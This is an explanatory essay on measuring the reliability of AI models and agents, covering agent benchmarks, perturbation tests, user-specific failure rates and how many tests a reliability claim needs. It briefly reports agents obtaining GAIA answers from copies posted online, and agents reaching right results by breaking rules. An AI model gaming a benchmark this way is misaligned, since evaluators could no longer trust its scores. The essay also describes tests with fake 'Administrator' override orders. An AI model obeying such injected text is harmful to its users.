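The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the team used the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero where possible. Results still varied because of hardware rounding, server load and other factors.

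Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They handled broken tools well but reworded requests less well. Newer models were much better calibrated, though on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

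The choice of weights could have produced this result, since the three dimensions need not count equally. The tracker publishes all the sub-scores, so we can check. This table compares the five least accurate agents with the five most accurate. The last column gives the rise as a share of the largest rise possible, because a score that starts at 0.90 has little room to improve.

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Share of possible rise |
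|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 20% |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 53% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% |

Accuracy differs by 44 points between the groups. Overall reliability differs by 12, and no weighting of its three dimensions would raise that above 25, so reliability lags accuracy whatever the weights. The lag looks smaller in the last column than in the raw scores. Most of the lag comes from consistency. Calibration achieved 69% of its possible rise, a slightly larger share than accuracy did, so a company that cared only about calibration could fairly conclude that reliability had kept up.

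Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends partly on it. An agent that states its average success rate for every task gives no indication of which tasks it will fail, yet it scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. Some of the rise in predictability therefore comes from accuracy itself, which makes the lag in the other dimensions more striking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the metrics separate and sets a minimum for each before testing starts, so it doesn't need to weight them. That suits a bank better than an average, which would let good robustness make up for poor consistency.

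Two benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about agents in general, especially when the size of the trend differs between them. On τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The team also used only one harness for each benchmark. While revising the paper, they found and blocked several ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies posted online.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable. The tests do not include the leading models of December 2026, so it is unclear whether reliability still lags behind accuracy.

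*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts in groups of four related questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right and at least one answer right in every group, but they got every answer right in only 85.8% of groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

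Much of that drop comes from requiring all four attempts to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds 96% of the time, all four succeed 85% of the time, and at 98% they all succeed 92% of the time. The scores are close to what independent errors would produce. If the errors had been concentrated in a few groups, more groups would have been free of them, and a user could have learned which questions to avoid. The selection of prompts for the exam also favoured surprising failures, and 73% of the wrong answers across all the models involved visual perception, so a person who never uploads a picture would probably see fewer errors.

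One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every task will succeed eight times in a row 99% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that agents are far from that accurate on realistic work. Another objection is that consistency is not always good, since a brainstorming assistant should not produce the same ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop metrics that don't suit them. This is reasonable, but it means a single published reliability score will be wrong for many readers.

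### Changing the question by degrees

Altered inputs can show how a model responds when a request is worded differently, which repeated runs of the same request cannot. In 2024, a team at Apple created GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate new versions of 100 school mathematics problems. The team also tested the effect of adding a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the apples in a problem were small. One such clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026).

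Golsefid changed the same 100 problems in seven ways, each with five levels. Six of the changes leave the right answer the same, while the seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline or point out what is wrong. An AI model wrote 5,673 altered problems, and automatic checks, some of them by other AI judges, accepted 4,473. Four models then answered all the accepted problems.

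The framework records two main results for each type of change. *Stability* is the share of correct answers, with more weight on problems whose text changed more:

stability = Σ (correctness × amount of change) ÷ Σ (amount of change)

The *collapse point* is the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. For o4-mini, which got 98% of the originals right, the threshold is about 78%. A dash means the model never collapsed.

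| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors | – | – | – | Level 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | Level 1 | – |
| Extra background | – | – | Level 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable version | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

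GSM-Symbolic made it widely known that irrelevant sentences in a math problem can lead models to wrong answers. The newer, stronger models had largely overcome this weakness. With irrelevant sentences added, o4-mini had a stability of 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.95, both close to their accuracy on the original problems. GPT-4o mini, an older model, fell from 0.89 to 0.68. The comparison with GSM-Symbolic is rough because the added sentences differed from Apple's. Both of the stronger models date from 2025, and the current leading models are unlikely to do worse.

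All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions and with questions based on an impossible premise. The conflicting instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to use another method to a fake "Administrator" order to override the task. Obeying one may not always be an error. A model should ignore such an order if it comes from a web page the model is reading, but here it was part of the user's own message, and a user who writes "ignore the above" may mean it.

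The failures are clearer on questions with impossible premises, such as one that describes a class of 20 pupils including 25 girls and asks how many are boys. GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 7–8% of these problems as impossible and otherwise calculated an answer, while Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, recognised 47%. All four did far better when information was missing, declining to answer or objecting to 92–95% of those questions. The prompt asked for a final number in a fixed format, which discourages objections, but the models did object to missing information under the same prompt. The difference may be that a model can still calculate something from an impossible premise but can't finish the sum when a number is missing.

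The five levels of unanswerable question are different kinds of problem rather than degrees of one problem, so a collapse at "level 3" means that the models did badly on values nobody can know yet. An AI judge scored these answers, and Golsefid did not check its scores against human ratings. The study is most useful for finding a model's weak points, and its figures for four older models will date quickly.

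School problems may also make rewording look safer than it is, because a reworded sum still has the same solution. But an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may run a different web search and build on whatever it finds. Rabanser and colleagues saw clear drops from rewording on GAIA for several models that coped well on τ-bench.

### Reliability for a particular user

If a model fails on questions with impossible premises, how often a company's customers get a wrong answer depends partly on how often they ask such questions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability is therefore a property of a service as used by particular people for a particular purpose, not of a model alone.

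The argument comes from software engineering, where reliability means the probability that a system does what is required, without failure, under stated conditions. The conditions include an *operational profile*, the distribution of requests that the system actually receives. In the simplest case,

failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x)

where P(x) is the share of use that consists of request x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. For a model whose answers vary, F(x) can be the chance of failing on x.

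If an investment assistant gets 1% of definitions and 20% of tax calculations wrong, a beginner who asks for definitions 90% of the time and tax calculations the other 10% will see a failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. An accountant for whom 70% of requests are tax calculations and the rest are definitions will see 14.3%. Both rates are accurate for the requests each user makes. Zhao cites a real case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user's success rate could be anywhere between the two, depending on the mix of questions.

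What counts as a failure also depends on the user. An awkward phrase in an email matters only to some people. An answer that gives the return on a fund's Direct plan is right for an investor who holds that plan but wrong for one who holds the Regular plan.

### Looking for faults and estimating how often they matter

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. *Debug testing* is meant to find failures that developers can fix, so it favours hard and unusual cases. *Acceptance testing* is meant to establish whether a system is reliable enough to use, so it needs cases that resemble normal use.

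The number of faults in a program is a poor measure of its reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a study of nine large IBM products published in 1984, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many.

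Most AI benchmarks are closer to debug testing. GSM-Symbolic and the impossible-premise questions show that a weakness exists, but not how often people encounter it. Debug tests can still help estimate the failure rate in real use if the tester corrects for how the cases were chosen. Suppose risky requests make up 5% of real use but half of a test, and the assistant fails on 20% of them and 1% of the others. The raw failure rate in the test is 10.5%. Weighted by real use, it is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or just under 2%. A predictor such as ADeLe could help testers pick the risky requests. The correction cannot account for kinds of request that the test left out.

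ShellBench, released in November 2026, comes closer to real use than most tests of agents. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ShellBench's designers modelled 100 everyday tasks on more than 10 million real interactions with agents and supplied the messy emails, receipts and spreadsheets that such work involves. The best of 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%. One of the designers told Rubio-Licht (2026), for *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, that they wanted tasks that gave "good signals on how the models were performing". Tasks chosen to separate models may not match the mix of tasks that any one user has, so 62.5% is not an estimate of one person's success rate.

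Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition of reliability can yet apply to general agents. Nobody can list all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet, and it is unclear what counts as failure, since an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. They prefer to measure behaviour now and formalise later. Zhao agrees that full agents need further work and presents the method as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole. The disagreement matters less for a narrow product. A company whose assistant answers billing questions has records of what customers ask and can define a wrong answer. The maker of a general chatbot has no single usage profile, though it could estimate separate rates for different groups of users.

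### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to claim that its assistant fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. It draws requests at random from real use, marks each answer correctly, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999^n. To make the claim with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

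0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is 3 divided by the failure rate if none fail. If one test fails, supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests. The Princeton study ran each task five times, and even five successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Five runs per task can show that agents are inconsistent on average, but not that an agent is safe to leave alone with a particular task.

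A low average failure rate in testing is not enough either. Zhao imagines a company that will accept a support assistant only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The failure rate in the test is 1.8%, but the upper limit of the estimate is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the assistant yet. Twelve failures in about 670 conversations would give roughly those figures. If the true rate is 1.8%, the company would need to test about 1,500 conversations to bring the upper limit below 2.5%.

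### Conversations, marking errors and updates

The calculation assumes that tests are independent, and replies in one conversation are not. An assistant that misreads the first message may carry the mistake through the next nine. The formula that Kohli used to turn correlated judges into independent votes gives a rough idea of the effect. If 3,000 replies come from 300 conversations of ten replies each, and the correlation within a conversation is 0.3, they are worth

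3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 811 independent tests

With no failures, that supports a claim of about 1 in 270, not 1 in 1,000. Different conversations can also be linked, for instance if they all rely on the same outdated document. One remedy is to count each conversation as a single test. This is also closer to what users care about, but 3,000 tests then require 3,000 conversations.

Marking errors weaken the claim too. If the marker misses half of the failures, 3,000 tests with no recorded failures support only a failure rate below 1 in 500. The AI judge in the studies of Indian funds missed many wrong answers when it did not know what the user meant. More tests with such a judge would not reduce that error, so some of the budget should pay for experts to check a sample.

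Finally, the evidence applies to one version of the service. According to Zhao, the things that can change include the model's weights, the developer's hidden instructions, the documents the service retrieves, the filters and the rules that decide which model handles a request. The users may change as well, for example when a tax deadline brings in questions that were rare in the sample. A team that can mark 100 conversations a day needs a month to mark 3,000. If the provider replaces the model in the third week, the team can't simply combine the results from before and after. Even if the new model is better on average, it may fail on requests that the old one handled. Zhao suggests recording in advance which changes invalidate a result, monitoring a small sample continuously, and repeating the larger test after any of those changes.
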